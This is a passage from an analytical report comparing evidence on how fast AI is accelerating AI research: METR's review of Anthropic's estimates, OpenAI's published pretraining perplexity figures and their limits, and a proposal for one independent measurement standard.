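| Slack polls, October | Up to 12 times | Individual staff's opinion of their own work |
| Staff poll, March | 4 times (median) | Individual staff's opinion of their own work |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Growth in benchmark scores, without the newest unreleased models |
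| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 times | Growth in benchmark scores across the industry |

METR's result doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic said in September. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, slightly less than a doubling. Both numbers are too uncertain to tell whether the true multiple is above or below two.

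Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement adds little support for them because he and METR saw the same data.

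METR's conclusion is easier to believe because, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic, on the sensitive question of whether the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they already had, though it accepted that the models posed little catastrophic risk.

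Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* had reached a more sceptical conclusion in September. He read the companies' charts as showing that models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. But OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates on researchers' requests had generally risen from January to July, though it and Naam may have been describing different tasks. Naam could use only what companies had published. Mowshowitz, who thinks progress is accelerating, accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the trend is otherwise unchanged. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on unreleased models.

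### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November OpenAI published measurements that AI companies normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well its models predict text after pre-training, before later training teaches them to reason at length or use tools. The measure is log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens, if a model gives the correct next token a probability p each time,

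**log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens**

A lower number means better predictions, and a model that always predicted the correct next token with certainty would score 0. The table gives the figures reported in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It also converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

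| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

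These numbers are more credible because they are specific and because publishing them helped OpenAI's competitors. But OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. OpenAI admits that the sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

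Changes in how models divide text into tokens can distort the comparison. Suppose a model divides a text into 100 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. A second model predicts the whole text equally well but divides it into 90 longer tokens. Its total is also 90, but its log-perplexity is 1.00 per token, so it looks worse. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz was concerned that the figures may not be corrected for this.

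According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged that the measure also misses improvements outside pre-training, most notably step-by-step reasoning. This is a large omission, because the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and could do far more.

OpenAI's curve improved steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. He had an obvious reason to give automation more credit, since OpenAI had announced its research intern 11 weeks earlier. His explanation differs from METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but both could be right because they concern different companies and Pachocki was discussing only pre-training.

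### One definition for every company

Anthropic's 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a ratio of running times. An outside body could settle much of the disagreement by applying one definition to every company. Anthropic and OpenAI already both use categories from Epoch AI, Anthropic for its levels of automation and OpenAI for sorting its agents' work by research activity. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce its index with outside validation.

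The outside body would draw tasks at random from each company's records and have people rate them without knowing which company they came from. With 400 tasks from a company, a share of 26% would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a small team could do the work. To compare pre-training, the body could give every company's models the same unpublished text and measure the error per character instead of per token, so that different tokenizers don't skew the comparison. It could publish the results without revealing the tasks or the companies' methods.

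The same body would also have to measure how much computing power each company uses and how fast its models improve, including the unreleased ones. If AI's share of the work kept rising over several rounds but the models improved no faster than extra computing power would explain, the sceptics would have good evidence that the companies are measuring activity rather than progress. If several companies' models improved faster as AI took on more of the work, and computing power couldn't account for it, the insiders' claims would be much harder to dismiss.
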